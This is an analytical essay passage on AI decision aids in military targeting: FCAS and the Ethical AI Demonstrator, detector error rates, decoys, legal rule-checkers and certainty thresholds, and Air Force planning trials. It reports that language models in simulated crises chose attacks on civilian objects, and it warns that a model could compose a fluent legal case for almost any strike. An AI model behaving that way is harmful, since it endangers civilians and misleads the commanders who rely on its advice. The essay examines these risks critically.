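Koch recognises part of this limit. He writes that self-critical machines require people who can criticise machines, and that AI should keep its users alert and teach them how it arrives at its proposals. This is hard to combine with his hope that automation will relieve soldiers of routine work, because people often learn what normal data look like by doing that work.

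### Why most of a good detector's marks can be wrong

How far a commander should trust a "hostile" label depends on how rare hostile targets are. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of the 1,000 vehicles in an area are hostile. A detector labels 95% of the hostile vehicles as hostile (its sensitivity), but also 5% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). That is 19 hostile vehicles and 49 harmless ones, so only 19 of its 68 "hostile" labels, or 28%, are correct.

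The manufacturer could truthfully advertise that the detector classifies 95% of all vehicles correctly, and a commander could easily conclude that each vehicle it marks as hostile is 95% certain to be hostile. That would be true in a convoy where half the vehicles are hostile, but 95% would be far too high for the same detector on an ordinary road, where few of them are.

A second sensor can make the marks much more accurate. Suppose the software keeps a mark only if a radio receiver with the same two rates agrees with the camera, and the two sensors' errors are independent. On average, about 18 hostile vehicles and 2.5 harmless ones keep their marks, so 88% of the marks are right. Each independent mark multiplies the odds that a vehicle is hostile by 95 ÷ 5 = 19. The odds start at 20 to 980, rise to 19 to 49 after the first mark, and reach about 7 to 1 after the second. However, the force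 now misses about two hostile vehicles instead of one.

If the second sensor makes exactly the same errors as the first, it confirms all 68 marks and adds no information. Real sensors usually share some errors but not all. If 20 of the 49 harmless trucks have equipment that fools both sensors, and the second sensor filters out the other 29 as before, 46% of the remaining marks are correct. The number of sensors is therefore a poor guide to accuracy until a tester has checked how often they make the same errors.

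A commander who checks the software's camera image is a second sensor, but hardly an independent one, which was the worry in the essay from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. If the lookalikes fool both her and the software, she approves all 68 marks, and 49 of them are still wrong. She may know something the image doesn't show, such as that farmers bring their trucks to the village market on Thursdays. That knowledge is an independent source, but only if she has time to think of it.

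Even agreement between people and AI may mean less than it seems. Rieks reports that the German Air Force successfully tested an operations-planning AI trained on exercises and simulations. The operators said they would always have made the choice it suggested. This made Rieks uneasy, because an adviser that only repeats what people already think is no help. If the AI learned from exercises that the same air force had planned, its agreement with the operators is poor evidence that either was right.

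### The Ethical AI Demonstrator

Koch's group built the Ethical AI Demonstrator to let officers experience such decisions in a simulation. According to Fraunhofer FKIE's *Explainable AI* (2021), former fighter pilots were to take part in the project, which was meant to lay the foundations for the certification and ethical approval of FCAS.

Koch and Thomas Grohs, who was chief engineer for FCAS at Airbus, describe a scenario around the Swiss town of Affoltern in *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS*. The mission is to destroy an enemy power relay station, and the enemy has concentrated SA-22 air-defence vehicles nearby. The SA-22 is a Russian system, usually mounted on a truck, with two double-barrelled cannons and twelve missiles that reach 20 to 40 kilometres. It needs about five minutes to get ready to fire, but only four to six seconds to launch a missile after acquiring a target. An operator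 who wants to protect the pilots therefore has to find it early.

The SA-22 is also hard to recognise. Its crew can hide the weapons under a tarpaulin and use different camouflage schemes, and many civilian and friendly military trucks look similar. Some SA-22s, such as those of the United Arab Emirates, are mounted on German trucks. A detector that has learned to associate the weapon with a Russian truck could miss them, and one that has learned to mark the German model could also mark many commercial trucks in the area.

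The officer plays the operator of the sensors on a remote carrier that flies ahead of the pilots. According to FCAS Forum's *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (2021), the task is to assess as many vehicle tracks as possible in a limited time, using artificial video. Koch's 2022 plan has the officer detect, identify and track the vehicles both with and without AI, for comparison. With AI, the software highlights the relevant vehicles and displays each one's type and the software's level of certainty. The officer can then open a dialogue about any of them before confirming the target.

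The dialogue can show an enlarged image in which the software highlights the parts of the vehicle it has recognised. If the software has misidentified a ladder as a radar mast, the officer may notice. But the image comes from the same camera, so it doesn't help if the tarpaulin hides the decisive part.

The officer can also add data from other sources and see which sensor, if any, "tipped the scales" for a classification as hostile, along with the confidence for each type of sensor. I think this may be the most useful part of the design, because it shows the officer how many sensors the label depends on. If the camera alone decided and the receiver has picked up no radar, the officer knows that the label is probably closer to 28% than to 88%. The lack of a radar signal doesn't prove the label wrong, however, since an SA-22 crew may have switched its radar off.

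In the last part of the dialogue, software checks, as far as fixed algorithms can, whether an attack would comply with the rules of engagement, and the officer confirms the result.

These functions are Koch's main example of reflective assistance. But the dialogue is optional and the task rewards speed, so an officer who has to get through as many tracks as possible will be tempted to skip it, especially for vehicles that the software labels with high certainty. Yet a tarpaulin or a deliberate deception may have caused those labels. A better design would open the dialogue automatically when a single sensor has decided the classification, and leave it optional otherwise. Koch also wrote that AI alone was designating the targets at the time. He acknowledged that one could see this as unethical and wanted to study manual designation as well.

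There seem to be no published results on whether any of this works. *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Oßwald, Bartolosch and colleagues, 2023) presents the simulation and its explanations as a contribution to the ethical debate, and its abstract gives no figures on how users performed. Koch has since described a more modest purpose. In the interview with Rieks, he said the demonstrator shows operators that an enemy can disrupt AI, and what AI can do, can barely do and cannot do. It also helps the air force, researchers and industry find out what they should require of such systems.

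A demonstration may be enough for that. But the comparison with and without AI was the most valuable part of the plan, because Bansal's experiment showed that explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong answers. Without results from that comparison, outsiders cannot tell whether the enlarged image helps officers reject a false SA-22 identification or only makes them more certain that it is correct.

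According to FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023), someone at a Berlin meeting that discussed the demonstrator cited the Patriot as a system that had worked with highly automated functions for 30 years "without raising any significant questions". But Patriot batteries had killed three allied airmen almost exactly twenty years earlier, and an expert panel had then criticised how much autonomy the batteries had. If the minutes are accurate, even people who meet to discuss responsible technology can forget the best-known failure in their field, which is another reason to want figures.

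### What remains of FCAS and the demonstrator

The expert commission discussed version 1.0 of the demonstrator in October 2022 and, with political decision-makers, version 2.0 in March 2023. In their slides, Koch and Grohs also proposed an extension that would let the air force try out the combat cloud in a prototyping laboratory. Koch still described the demonstrator as a working tool in 2024, but he did not mention it to Dickmann in June 2026. No later version seems to have appeared, and nobody seems to have announced the end of the demonstrator.

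Germany and France have given up the joint fighter, but they are continuing with the combat cloud, the part of FCAS that matters most for information. A German official called it the core of the programme and said it would go on as a "European system of systems", according to Shephard Media's *FCAS future fighter jet collapse*. In July, Chancellor Merz said the two countries would develop the cloud further "in a different format", as Fakti.bg's *Merz* reported. He gave no details. A European source told Rinke that the remaining systems might keep the name FCAS.

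Germany has two main options for a fighter, according to finanzen.at's *Pistorius will bis März Entscheidung über Kampfjet-Kooperation* (2026). It can join Britain, Italy and Japan in their Global Combat Air Programme, or Airbus can develop an aircraft with other European partners for the early 2040s. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Germany a place in October. But Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, noted in UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners* that the three countries spent years agreeing on their contracts, and that German entry could mean a lengthy revision.

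The choice probably matters for Koch's ideas too. As a late partner, Germany might have little influence on how a British, Italian and Japanese cockpit displays the sources of a label. Airbus commissioned the demonstrator, and if people there are still interested, it could carry over the demonstrator's ideas more easily.

### Decoys, lost links and too much information

A detector's error rates come from tests, and an enemy has every reason to make the detector perform worse than it did in those tests. In its mass attacks on Ukraine in 2025, Russia mixed cheap decoy drones with armed ones, which forced the defenders to divert attention and sometimes ammunition to aircraft that carried no explosives. Decoys on the ground work similarly. Suppose the enemy adds 40 dummy launchers to the 1,000 vehicles, and a sensor flags each dummy as a launcher as often as it would flag a real one.

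| Invented case | Marks that are right, camera only | Marks that are right, camera and receiver agree |
|---|---|---|
| No dummies | 28% | 88% |
| 40 dummies that fool only the camera | 18% | 81% |
| 40 dummies that fool both sensors | 18% | 32% |

A dummy made of wood and canvas fools only the camera, so the second sensor is quite effective at exposing it. If the enemy adds a transmitter that imitates the launcher's radar, the second sensor loses most of its benefit. The transmitter makes each dummy more expensive, which helps the attacker somewhat, but probably not enough to rely on.

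An enemy can also cut the link between the sensors and the people who depend on them. Shephard Media reported in 2026 that Hezbollah's fibre-optic drones had exposed a gap in Israel's defences in southern Lebanon. Such a drone receives its commands through a thin cable that unwinds behind it, so radio jamming does not affect it. Operators accept kilometres of trailing cable, which suggests how unreliable radio links have become near a front. A remote carrier that flies ahead of fast jets can hardly use a cable, and the 2023 minutes single out communication failure as a technical challenge for FCAS.

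A lost link does more harm if the screen doesn't show it. Suppose the remote carrier loses contact while the suspected launcher is driving at 40 kilometres per hour. Three minutes later, the launcher could be 2 kilometres away in any direction. If the screen still shows the launcher at its last known position, the commander may attack whatever has arrived there since.

Rieks argued in 2024 for keeping a pilot close to the machines because the data connection may fail and because a pilot's experience remains crucial in situations that a machine may not recognise. The end of the joint fighter makes this arrangement less certain. Germany's existing Eurofighters could carry that pilot for a time. But if the remote carriers ever fly without a crewed aircraft nearby, the person responsible will have to reach them over links that the enemy is jamming.

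People can also receive more information than they can use. If an operator takes 2 minutes to check a mark, as in the earlier workload example, the camera's 68 marks take her more than two and a quarter hours. The 20 or 21 marks that the receiver confirms take about 41 minutes. A good second sensor therefore reduces the operator's workload as well as saving lives, although the force misses one more launcher. Adding a camera that covers another 1,000 vehicles instead doubles her work.

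Armed forces publish little about how often these problems have misled decision aids in recent wars. Koch told Dickmann that some European drones had shown significant shortcomings in real operations, including in Ukraine, while Chinese drone technology was highly mature. He did not say whether the sensors, the links or the software caused the shortcomings. His remark at least suggests that drones that perform well on a test range may still perform poorly at the front.

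### Designing for a picture that may be wrong

Independent sources are the best protection against error and deception. They should depend on different physical effects, such as light and radio waves, so that one trick is less likely to fool them all. Software that interprets different sensors should also learn from different training data where possible. To prevent data incest, every report needs a record of its origin that stays with it when other units pass it on, so that the cloud counts it only once. Koch wants networked systems to minimise redundancy, which makes sense for copies of the same report. But a programme that cut a second, independent observation of the vehicle to save bandwidth would lose most of the improvement from 28% to 88%.

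The picture also has to show where information is missing or uncertain. Koch writes that nobody can act responsibly without reliable knowledge about the limits of what they know, and that the display must make remaining inaccuracies and open questions easy to grasp. A designer could shade areas that no sensor has covered in the last few minutes and draw a growing circle around a vehicle that the sensors have lost. An operator with too many marks on the display can understand both at a glance but will not read a page of caveats.

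Words are a poor way to express certainty. Koch cites a scale from military reporting in which "possibly" means less than 30%, "likely" means 30 to 90% and "probable" means more than 90%. On that scale, a mark with a 32% chance of being right and one with an 88% chance are both "likely", although most commanders would want to treat them very differently. For the first mark, the display could instead show that about three in ten marks like it turn out to be right.

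Even that figure depends on a guess about how many hostile vehicles are in the area. If 10 of the 1,000 are hostile, only 16% of the camera's marks are right, and if 40 are hostile, 44% are right. The display should therefore give a range, because a single precise percentage would look more scientific but mostly hide the guess. The intelligence officer who supplied the estimate should be able to change it during the mission.

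The crew also needs a way to continue, or stop safely, without AI. Koch requires designers to verify "graceful degradation", meaning that a system loses its abilities step by step instead of all at once. One possible plan for the mission at the village would be:

| What fails | What the crew still has | What it stops doing |
|---|---|---|
| The detector, because of dummies | Raw images and the radio receiver | Attacking vehicles that only the camera has marked |
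| The link to the remote carrier | The last picture with its age, and the pilots' own sensors | Attacking a vehicle at its last known position |
| The combat cloud | Voice radio and each aircraft's own radar | Attacking on another unit's identification alone |

A fallback has to work without the component that has failed. If the raw images reach the crew only through the same cloud as the AI's labels, the crew loses both when the cloud fails. A fallback also has to work if a supplier fails. Koch told Dickmann that sovereign armed forces must understand how their algorithms work, control the data behind them, and be able to maintain and update them independently. According to a year-long German study he described, full sovereignty in AI is barely achievable. A simple fallback that Germany can maintain by itself would at least limit the damage if a foreign supplier stopped providing updates.

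Before the aircraft take off, planners need to know how much slower crews are without AI. If a crew with raw images and voice radio needs ten minutes to find and identify an SA-22, the vehicle will have been ready to fire for five of those minutes.

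## Writing law and rules of engagement into the system

A commander who is certain the vehicle at the village is an SA-22 still has to know whether she may attack it. It may be next to a clinic or outside the area her orders cover. Koch uses the term normative assistance for software that checks possible actions against law and rules of engagement. He expects the rules to be so complex, and the fighting so fast, that officers will need "synthetic legal advisors" to find the permitted options in time.

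He suggests starting with an assistant that handles only the simple part of the rules and lets the officer look up the reasons for each result. The software would take over more as operators come to trust it. Measured error rates would be a better basis for expanding its role than trust, since the West Point cadets followed an AI more readily merely because someone had described it as well tested.

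### Which rules can become conditions

Koch's procedure draws on comments by the German lawyer Tassilo Singer. Engineers and lawyers first sort the rules into those that a computer can test, such as a no-fly zone, and those that require someone to weigh one thing against another. His example of the second kind is proportionality, the ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Koch sees no technical solution for decisions about values, but he thinks software could handle a large portion of the rules of engagement at the tactical level. He includes the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, provided designers can set criteria that restrict the system's behaviour with a probability "bordering on certainty".

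The rules on who may be attacked may be hard to write into a system. In *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, Vestner (2024) notes that soldiers are often easy to tell from civilians when they wear uniforms. But civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and whether they are doing so depends partly on their intentions. Soldiers gain protection when they are too badly wounded to defend themselves. Vestner expects that states using AI will infer intentions from behaviour or disregard them. A farmer who carries a rifle to guard his sheep could then match the profile of a fighter.

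Other scholars think software can go further than Koch thinks it can. *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) gives each possible attack one number for its expected military advantage and another for the well-being of civilians. A coefficient, p, sets the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive. The model keeps the legal tests in explicit rules, so an investigator can see which tests an attack passed, and allows machine learning elsewhere, for example to recognise objects.

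They concede that finding the numbers is the hard part. Every commander would prefer five civilian deaths to ten, but reasonable commanders may disagree about whether to attack an enemy headquarters meeting in a museum or a hotel. In their model, either a commander supplies the values or software estimates them from formulas or human-labelled examples. Whoever sets p and labels the examples therefore makes the value judgement before knowing anything about the attacks it will apply to.

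Human Rights Watch has argued that nobody can quantify the targeting rules, so people must always make targeting decisions. Vestner thinks armed forces will quantify the rules anyway. The current legal standard is what a reasonable commander would have done in good faith. Vestner expects statistical certainty to replace that standard, even for decisions that people still make.

The line probably runs through the individual rules more than between them:

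| Rule | What software can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Area and time | Coordinates and clock | Whether the order still makes sense |
| Protected sites | Distance from every site on a list | Whether an unlisted building is a school |
| Distinction | Vehicle type, number of sensors, certainty | Whether an armed civilian is taking part in the fighting |
| Proportionality | Estimated number of people within range of the blast | Whether the harm would be excessive |
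| Precautions | Whether the crew has compared other weapons and times | Which precautions are feasible |

Even the middle column depends on somebody's knowledge of the place, because a list of protected sites is only as accurate as its last update. On 28 February 2026, a strike destroyed a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that US officials said an investigation had found the United States responsible. In a case like this, an automatic check helps only if the list shows the building as a school.

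### What a certainty threshold promises

One of Koch's conditions is a minimum probability that a target is a combatant. Below that minimum, the system may not classify the target as a combatant and cannot attack automatically. On the military reporting scale, "probable" means over 90%, so a force could write a rule that permits attacks only on "probable" targets.

Combining words and numbers in such a rule can cause errors. In ordinary English, "likely" and "probable" mean much the same, so an observer who writes "probable" out of habit can satisfy the condition by accident.

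A calculated percentage can also meet the required threshold for reasons unrelated to the target. The camera and radio receiver readings together give 88%, just below the threshold. If an intelligence officer raises the estimate of hostile vehicles in the area from 20 to 40, the same readings give 94%, which meets the threshold, although nobody has learned anything new about this vehicle. The system should therefore record who changed the estimate and why, and show the commander when a result depends on the change.

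If a force sets the threshold at 98% and each target has exactly a 98% chance of being correctly identified, the force should expect two wrong targets in 100 attacks and twenty in 1,000. These are averages, and if the errors are independent, there is still about a 13% chance that all of the first 100 targets are right. Targets that score above the threshold lower the expected number. Koch himself raises the objection that the parameter might imply that attacking two civilians in 100 attacks is acceptable. The ministry that chose 98% has in effect planned for twenty mistakes in 1,000 attacks, even though a single commander may never see one.

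In the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of its Maven Smart System, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The 98% figure is invented, however, and doesn't describe the accuracy of those strikes.

All this assumes the scores are well calibrated, meaning that 98 of every 100 targets with a score of 98% are hostile. If only 90 are, the force hits 100 wrong targets in 1,000 attacks while its screens show 98%. If nobody has checked the scores under the conditions of this campaign, the number of wrong targets is unknown, and raising the threshold to 99% may not reduce it.

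The law does not set a percentage either. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) question treating the certainty required for an attack as one fixed threshold. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* defends the Pentagon's view that commanders may act on a good-faith assessment of the information they have, and that some doubt does not always rule out an attack. On this view, a 90% threshold could be too strict for a launcher about to fire on the pilots and too lax for a truck beside a crowded market. A designer could program different thresholds for different circumstances, but somebody would still have to decide which circumstances apply.

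### One attack, rule by rule

At the village, the commander proposes to attack the suspected SA-22 with a missile from the remote carrier. The rules and values below are invented. The assistant runs the checks in well under a second and shows her this:

| Check | Rule | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Inside the mission zone | Current position | Met |
| Time | 13:00 to 16:00 | 14:10 | Met |
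| Protected sites | At least 300 metres away | Clinic at 420 metres; list two days old | Met |
| Certainty | Over 90%, from two kinds of sensor | Camera and receiver, 88% | Not met |
| People nearby | Clear image of the nearest 200 metres | Smoke over the eastern half | Unknown |
| Proportionality | Commander decides | Estimate incomplete | Open |
| Precautions | Commander decides | Smaller warhead available | Open |

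"Unknown" needs its own colour and must never count as "met". Programmers can easily get this wrong, because software that searches an image for people may return zero for both an empty street and a street full of smoke. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (2025) identifies three points where a lawful decision relies on intelligence: whether the target is a military objective, whether the attack is proportionate, and which precautions work. The smoke affects at least the judgments about proportionality and precautions.

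The assistant should also show what would change each result. Here, a second carrier with an infrared camera could raise the certainty and see through some of the smoke. Suppose it arrives after three minutes, the certainty rises to 96%, and the image shows a bus parked 80 metres from the vehicle. The attack now satisfies every rule that the assistant can check, but the commander still has to decide whether to wait for the bus to leave, use the smaller warhead or let the vehicle go. The software has to run the checks again just before launch, because the vehicle may have driven towards the clinic in the meantime. Zurek and colleagues likewise repeat their tests until the attack is carried out, and stop the attack if a change invalidates an earlier result.

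Koch wants the system to inform soldiers "in an appropriate manner" if they choose an action that breaks the law or the rules of engagement. He also wants operators to still be able to say "nevertheless". He leaves open whether that means stopping an attack the software permits or going ahead with one it flags, and a designer should treat the two very differently.

Stopping an attack should take one button and no explanation. The requirements for going ahead should depend on which rule blocks the attack. If the vehicle launches a missile at the pilots while the screen still shows 88%, the commander has better evidence than the software and should be able to act on it. If the vehicle is too close to the clinic, she should at least need the consent of a superior who can see the same image. The automatic mode should have no override, which fits Koch's condition that the system cannot attack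 by itself below the threshold.

An override record has to contain the time, the version of the rules, the result of every check with the data behind it, and the image the commander saw. She can give her reason in a few spoken words, since she will not have time to type. The system should keep the same record when she approves an attack without an override. Otherwise investigators would know almost nothing about cases in which the officer and the system were both wrong. If crews keep overriding the same rule, somebody should find out whether the rule is bad or the crews have become careless.

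### Locks, keys and new orders

A crew under pressure might be tempted to lower the threshold from 98% to 80%, and an enemy might try to delete the clinic from the list. Koch therefore wants anti-tampering systems that block all automated attacks as soon as someone interferes with the controls. Only special keys could lift the block.

An enemy who can't take over a frigate's missile defence may instead trip such a lock shortly before an attack. The lock should therefore disable only the automatic mode and leave the crew able to fire by hand, although the missile examples showed that this helps little against eight missiles at once. Two officers on board should hold the keys together. If the only key is ashore or with the manufacturer, a broken radio link could leave the ship without its automatic defence for the rest of the fight.

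Koch also wants to allow "fine-tuning", so that a force can adjust the parameters to a mission or to its country's legal reservations. The lock has to distinguish permitted adjustments from tampering, which it can do with digital signatures that show who approved each change. But a signature only proves that someone with authority approved the change, and governments can loosen rules of engagement quickly. Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets* quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as promising "no stupid rules of engagement" in the war with Iran.

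Designers can limit the damage by keeping the law in a separate layer. Zurek and colleagues have a separate module for treaty obligations such as bans on certain weapons. If protected sites are also in that layer, a commander who extends the mission zone cannot remove the clinic's protection with the same command. Only the ministry's lawyers could change that layer. A government determined to break the law could still order them to change it, but more people would have to know about it.

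New orders also take time to reach everyone. Suppose a refugee corridor opens at 14:00, and a remote carrier that is allowed to attack automatically lost its link at 13:50. If its permission to attack expires 30 minutes after the last contact, it can attack vehicles in the corridor until 14:20. If the permission expires after five minutes, the carrier must stop attacking at 13:55, but an enemy can then stop it from attacking by jamming the link for five minutes. The shorter limit is usually better for attacks that can wait. Planners can also send each restriction well before it takes effect, and have every unit apply the stricter of the old and new versions until it has confirmed the new one.

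Before activating an update, the force should run it on a few hundred stored cases and have a lawyer review every case whose result has changed. If an order to extend the mission zone by ten kilometres also changes results inside the old zone, something has gone wrong.

### Fast checks and repeated mistakes

The main benefit of normative assistance is that fatigue doesn't affect it. On the third night of an attack, an officer may forget to check whether the list of protected sites has changed, but software will still check. A writer on The Cove, the Australian Army's forum, describes commanders who must answer for AI recommendations that they cannot fully audit, "on a clock that closes in ninety seconds". If software handles the distances and times immediately, the commander can use almost all of those seconds to consider the bus.

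Megan Ezekannagha makes a similar argument in the Strauss Center's *AI and U.S. Army Counterfire Under the Law of War* (2026) about AI that helps the US Army locate and attack enemy artillery. She thinks such systems can strengthen compliance with the law by improving target validation, if soldiers use them properly.

The consistency is also a danger, because a mistake in a rule affects every attack. Such mistakes are easy to make. Zurek and colleagues describe the legal rule correctly in their text, but their formula for the proportionality test seems to have the inequality sign reversed. In their model, the number for civilian well-being rises as expected harm falls, and an attack passes if its military advantage is no greater than p times that number. Suppose p is 2 and civilian well-being is 3. An attack with an advantage of 5 passes and one with an advantage of 7 fails, although both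 harm civilians equally and the greater advantage should make that harm easier to justify.

Another of their tests covers the duty to choose the least harmful of several targets that offer comparable advantages. The formula compares only attacks whose advantages are exactly equal, so if two bridges score 7.01 and 7.02, it ignores the duty. These errors do little harm in a paper that proposes a framework, but in a fielded system each could affect thousands of attacks before anyone noticed. A lawyer who read only the written description of the formula would probably approve it, so lawyers should test the running software on cases whose answers they already know. Once they find an error, engineers can correct it everywhere at once, which is impossible with the habits of a thousand officers.

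A green light can mislead people even when every formula is correct. At the village, it would mean that the software has found no breach of the rules it can check, but a hurried commander may read it as legal approval. The display should never show a single light for the whole attack. It could instead show that five checks are complete and that two questions remain for the commander to answer. Even with this small change, crews might get used to answering the questions without thinking.

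Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) warns that turning complex assessments into numerical thresholds can narrow commanders' judgement and steer them towards the machine's choices. The loss of a village's only well, for example, is harder to quantify than civilian deaths. Many commanders would also distinguish between an attack that is certain to kill one civilian and one with a 10% chance of killing ten, but a model that uses expected values can treat them as the same because both have an expected toll of one.

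### Legal advice from language models

Rule checkers can't answer questions they weren't programmed for, so armed forces are becoming interested in language models, which can. Leaders in a large war may be unable to reach a lawyer, and their present legal training is insufficient, according to an article in the US Army's Field Artillery Professional Bulletin (2026). The University of Amsterdam's *LegAId* project expects commanders to ask chatbots for their state's legal position or for an assessment of a planned operation. The US military already requires its officers to use the chatbot platform GenAI.mil, according to the project, and the Dutch forces have their own model, DefGPT.

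Targeting may already include something similar. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Guardian report that Palantir's system, the basis of Maven, uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. CSIS's detailed description of Maven mentions comparing options by time, distance and fuel, but no legal check, so it is unclear whether the function checks a strike against a list of rules or composes an argument for it. Composing an argument would be much more dangerous, because a fluent one can be found for almost any strike.

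Tests of language models give reason for caution. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested how well they complied with the law of war in 136 scenarios. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 92.0%, while a small model of the kind that could run on a device at the front scored 31.0%. A unit that has lost its communications link can use only the models on the devices it carries. How often a model refused had no relation to how well it complied, so refusals don't show that a model follows the law.

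Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of the violations. Attacks on protected sites accounted for 27% and the use of restricted weapons for 11%, and a simple list of sites and weapons could probably have caught many of these. A force that uses a language model should therefore run the model's suggestions through a simple rule checker, even if the model seems far more intelligent than the checker.

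*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three off-the-shelf models in 90 simulated crises. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. The models were choosing targets, not giving legal advice, and newer ones may do better. But according to Opinio Juris, there is a gap in the testing of language models, which began to be used for targeting later than image recognition.

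A chatbot can also give advice that its owners do not want to hear. Shortly after GenAI.mil launched, Wilkins reported in *Hegseth's New Pentagon AI* that its chatbot had been asked about a strike that killed two survivors of an earlier attack on a boat, and had called the order to kill them "unambiguously illegal". If the question described the strike accurately, the answer was probably right, because the law clearly protects the shipwrecked. But the chatbot had only that description to go on, and it might have given the opposite answer just as firmly if a few details had been changed.

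Buyers cannot assume that a supplier has settled these matters. Sari and Evans, in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, point out that companies have no duty to make their products comply with the law of armed conflict, and that Britain's defence ministry has published remarkably little legal guidance on military AI. A contract should therefore state which rules the software checks, who wrote them and who may change them.

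For now, a language model is probably most useful for finding the relevant paragraph in a long order and for prompting the crew to make checks they may have missed. An unnecessary prompt to check for a bus near the target delays the commander by a few seconds, but people may die if the model labels the attack lawful when a bus is there. The software should therefore block any output that declares an attack lawful.

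## Keeping more options open than the opponent

At the village, the rule that protects the clinic also removes some of the commander's options for dealing with the suspected SA-22. She can accept this if she has good alternatives. Koch's third task is to give her superiority of options, which could mean that she has more courses of action (the military term for alternative plans), that her plans stay open for longer, or that she can still hold, abort or change course after she has chosen.

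Planning software mostly helps by producing more plans. Keeping those plans open takes fuel and equipment, such as a tanker that lets pilots circle for another half hour. Changing course depends on the weapon and the radio link. For example, nobody can call back a fire-and-forget missile. A ministry that buys planning software may therefore get more plans without gaining any freedom to act on them.

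Even people who run such programmes confuse finding options with keeping them open. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs a US Air Force battle management team, said that machines explore many courses of action, "ensuring options remain open as the situation develops", according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. His example is a bomber that can attack from several directions, each needing different support, such as refuelling. A computer can list the directions in seconds, but each stays open only while its support is within reach. If two routes depend on the same tanker, sending it to support one closes the other.

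### Why thirty plans can amount to three

A usable option is lawful, feasible, distinct from the others and still open when the commander decides. Suppose, with invented figures, that her mission is to destroy an enemy relay station behind the village, and that software offers her 30 plans. Twelve are lawful, because the others endanger the clinic or cross a neutral country. Six of the twelve are feasible with the fuel and weapons at hand. Three of those six are minor variations, such as the same attack from a slightly different height. That leaves three plans:

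| Plan | Open for | Staff decides in 3 minutes | In 6 minutes | In 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the vehicle before it enters the village | 4 minutes | Available | Gone | Gone |
| Send the pilots around it | 9 minutes | Available | Available | Gone |
| Keep the pilots back and hit the station with a long-range missile | 20 minutes | Available | Available | Available |

A longer list can even leave an officer with fewer options. If she needs 10 seconds to keep or reject each of the 30 plans, she finishes after 5 minutes, when it is too late to attack the vehicle in the open. If the list has 60 plans but the same three usable ones, she needs 10 minutes, and by then only one of the three is left. Software that reliably screens out unlawful plans shortens the reading.

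She can work out which of her options the SA-22's crew could close, for example by putting a second launcher on the detour. This is easier than comparing how many options each side has, because she rarely knows theirs. The comparison would not help much anyway, since the crew may have only two choices, to stay or to drive off, and still be better placed than she is if both remain open all afternoon.

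### What to do with the minutes saved

Suppose new software cuts the staff's work from 6 minutes to 3. The commander can act 3 minutes earlier or use the time for checking. Acting early lets her attack the vehicle in the open. But if the camera and the radio receiver together make the label 88% certain, she would hit the wrong vehicle in about 12 of every 100 such attacks. A second drone with an infrared camera could show whether the label is right by minute 6. By then the vehicle will be in the village, but the detour will still be open, so she gives up only the riskiest plan by checking.

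If the pilots were already within range of the vehicle's missiles, waiting could kill them, so she should use the saved minutes to act sooner. Acting sooner also makes sense when a step is easy to reverse. She can turn the pilots away at minute 3, keep checking, and send them back if the vehicle is a lorry. An attack cannot be reversed, so she should check first whenever she will still have a tolerable option afterwards.

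A check is worth its time if the chance that it changes the decision, multiplied by the harm that change would prevent, is greater than the value of the options that expire during the check. Nobody will calculate this in 3 minutes, but planners can turn it into a standing order, such as one that has crews wait for a second sensor as long as the pilots can still turn.

Without such an order, crews will probably use the time saved to handle more targets. After a US trial in May 2026, Captain Adam Sochia said the software let his team complete five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. But if a crew fills an hour with six taskings, it has only about ten minutes for each and gains no extra time to check them.

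### What the US Air Force measured

Ohlund's team and its partners have tested planning software in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the 2025 trials, companies and a team of military programmers had two weeks or less to build tools for one step of battle management. Many of the published figures come from Deb Henley, who works in Air Force public affairs, so the Air Force is largely reporting on its own project.

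| Trial | Task | Comparison | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Work out what can be done about a contact | Crews without the tools, then with them | Decision time cut to a seventh | Three times as many valid solutions; errors on par with people |
| DASH 2 | Match weapons to targets | Crews without and with software | 10 plans in about 8 seconds; people made 3 in about 16 minutes | Accuracy officially on par with people; some plans not viable |
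| DASH 3 | Build a fuller plan with supporting forces | US, Canadian and British personnel | Under 1 minute; people took about 19 | Best tool 97% viable; people 48% |

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first trial. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, handled one scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new software. Because they all used the existing tools first, some of the improvement may come from practice. Having half the crews start with the software would have shown how much.

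Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that in the second trial, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, or one every 0.6 seconds, which is too many for any crew to read. Henley also reports that a single adjustment would have raised one algorithm's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. At 70%, 90 of every 300 recommendations would be invalid, and the crew would have to identify them.

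Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, told reporters that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. A plan with such an error looks complete, and a commander may not discover the problem until the drone arrives above cloud.

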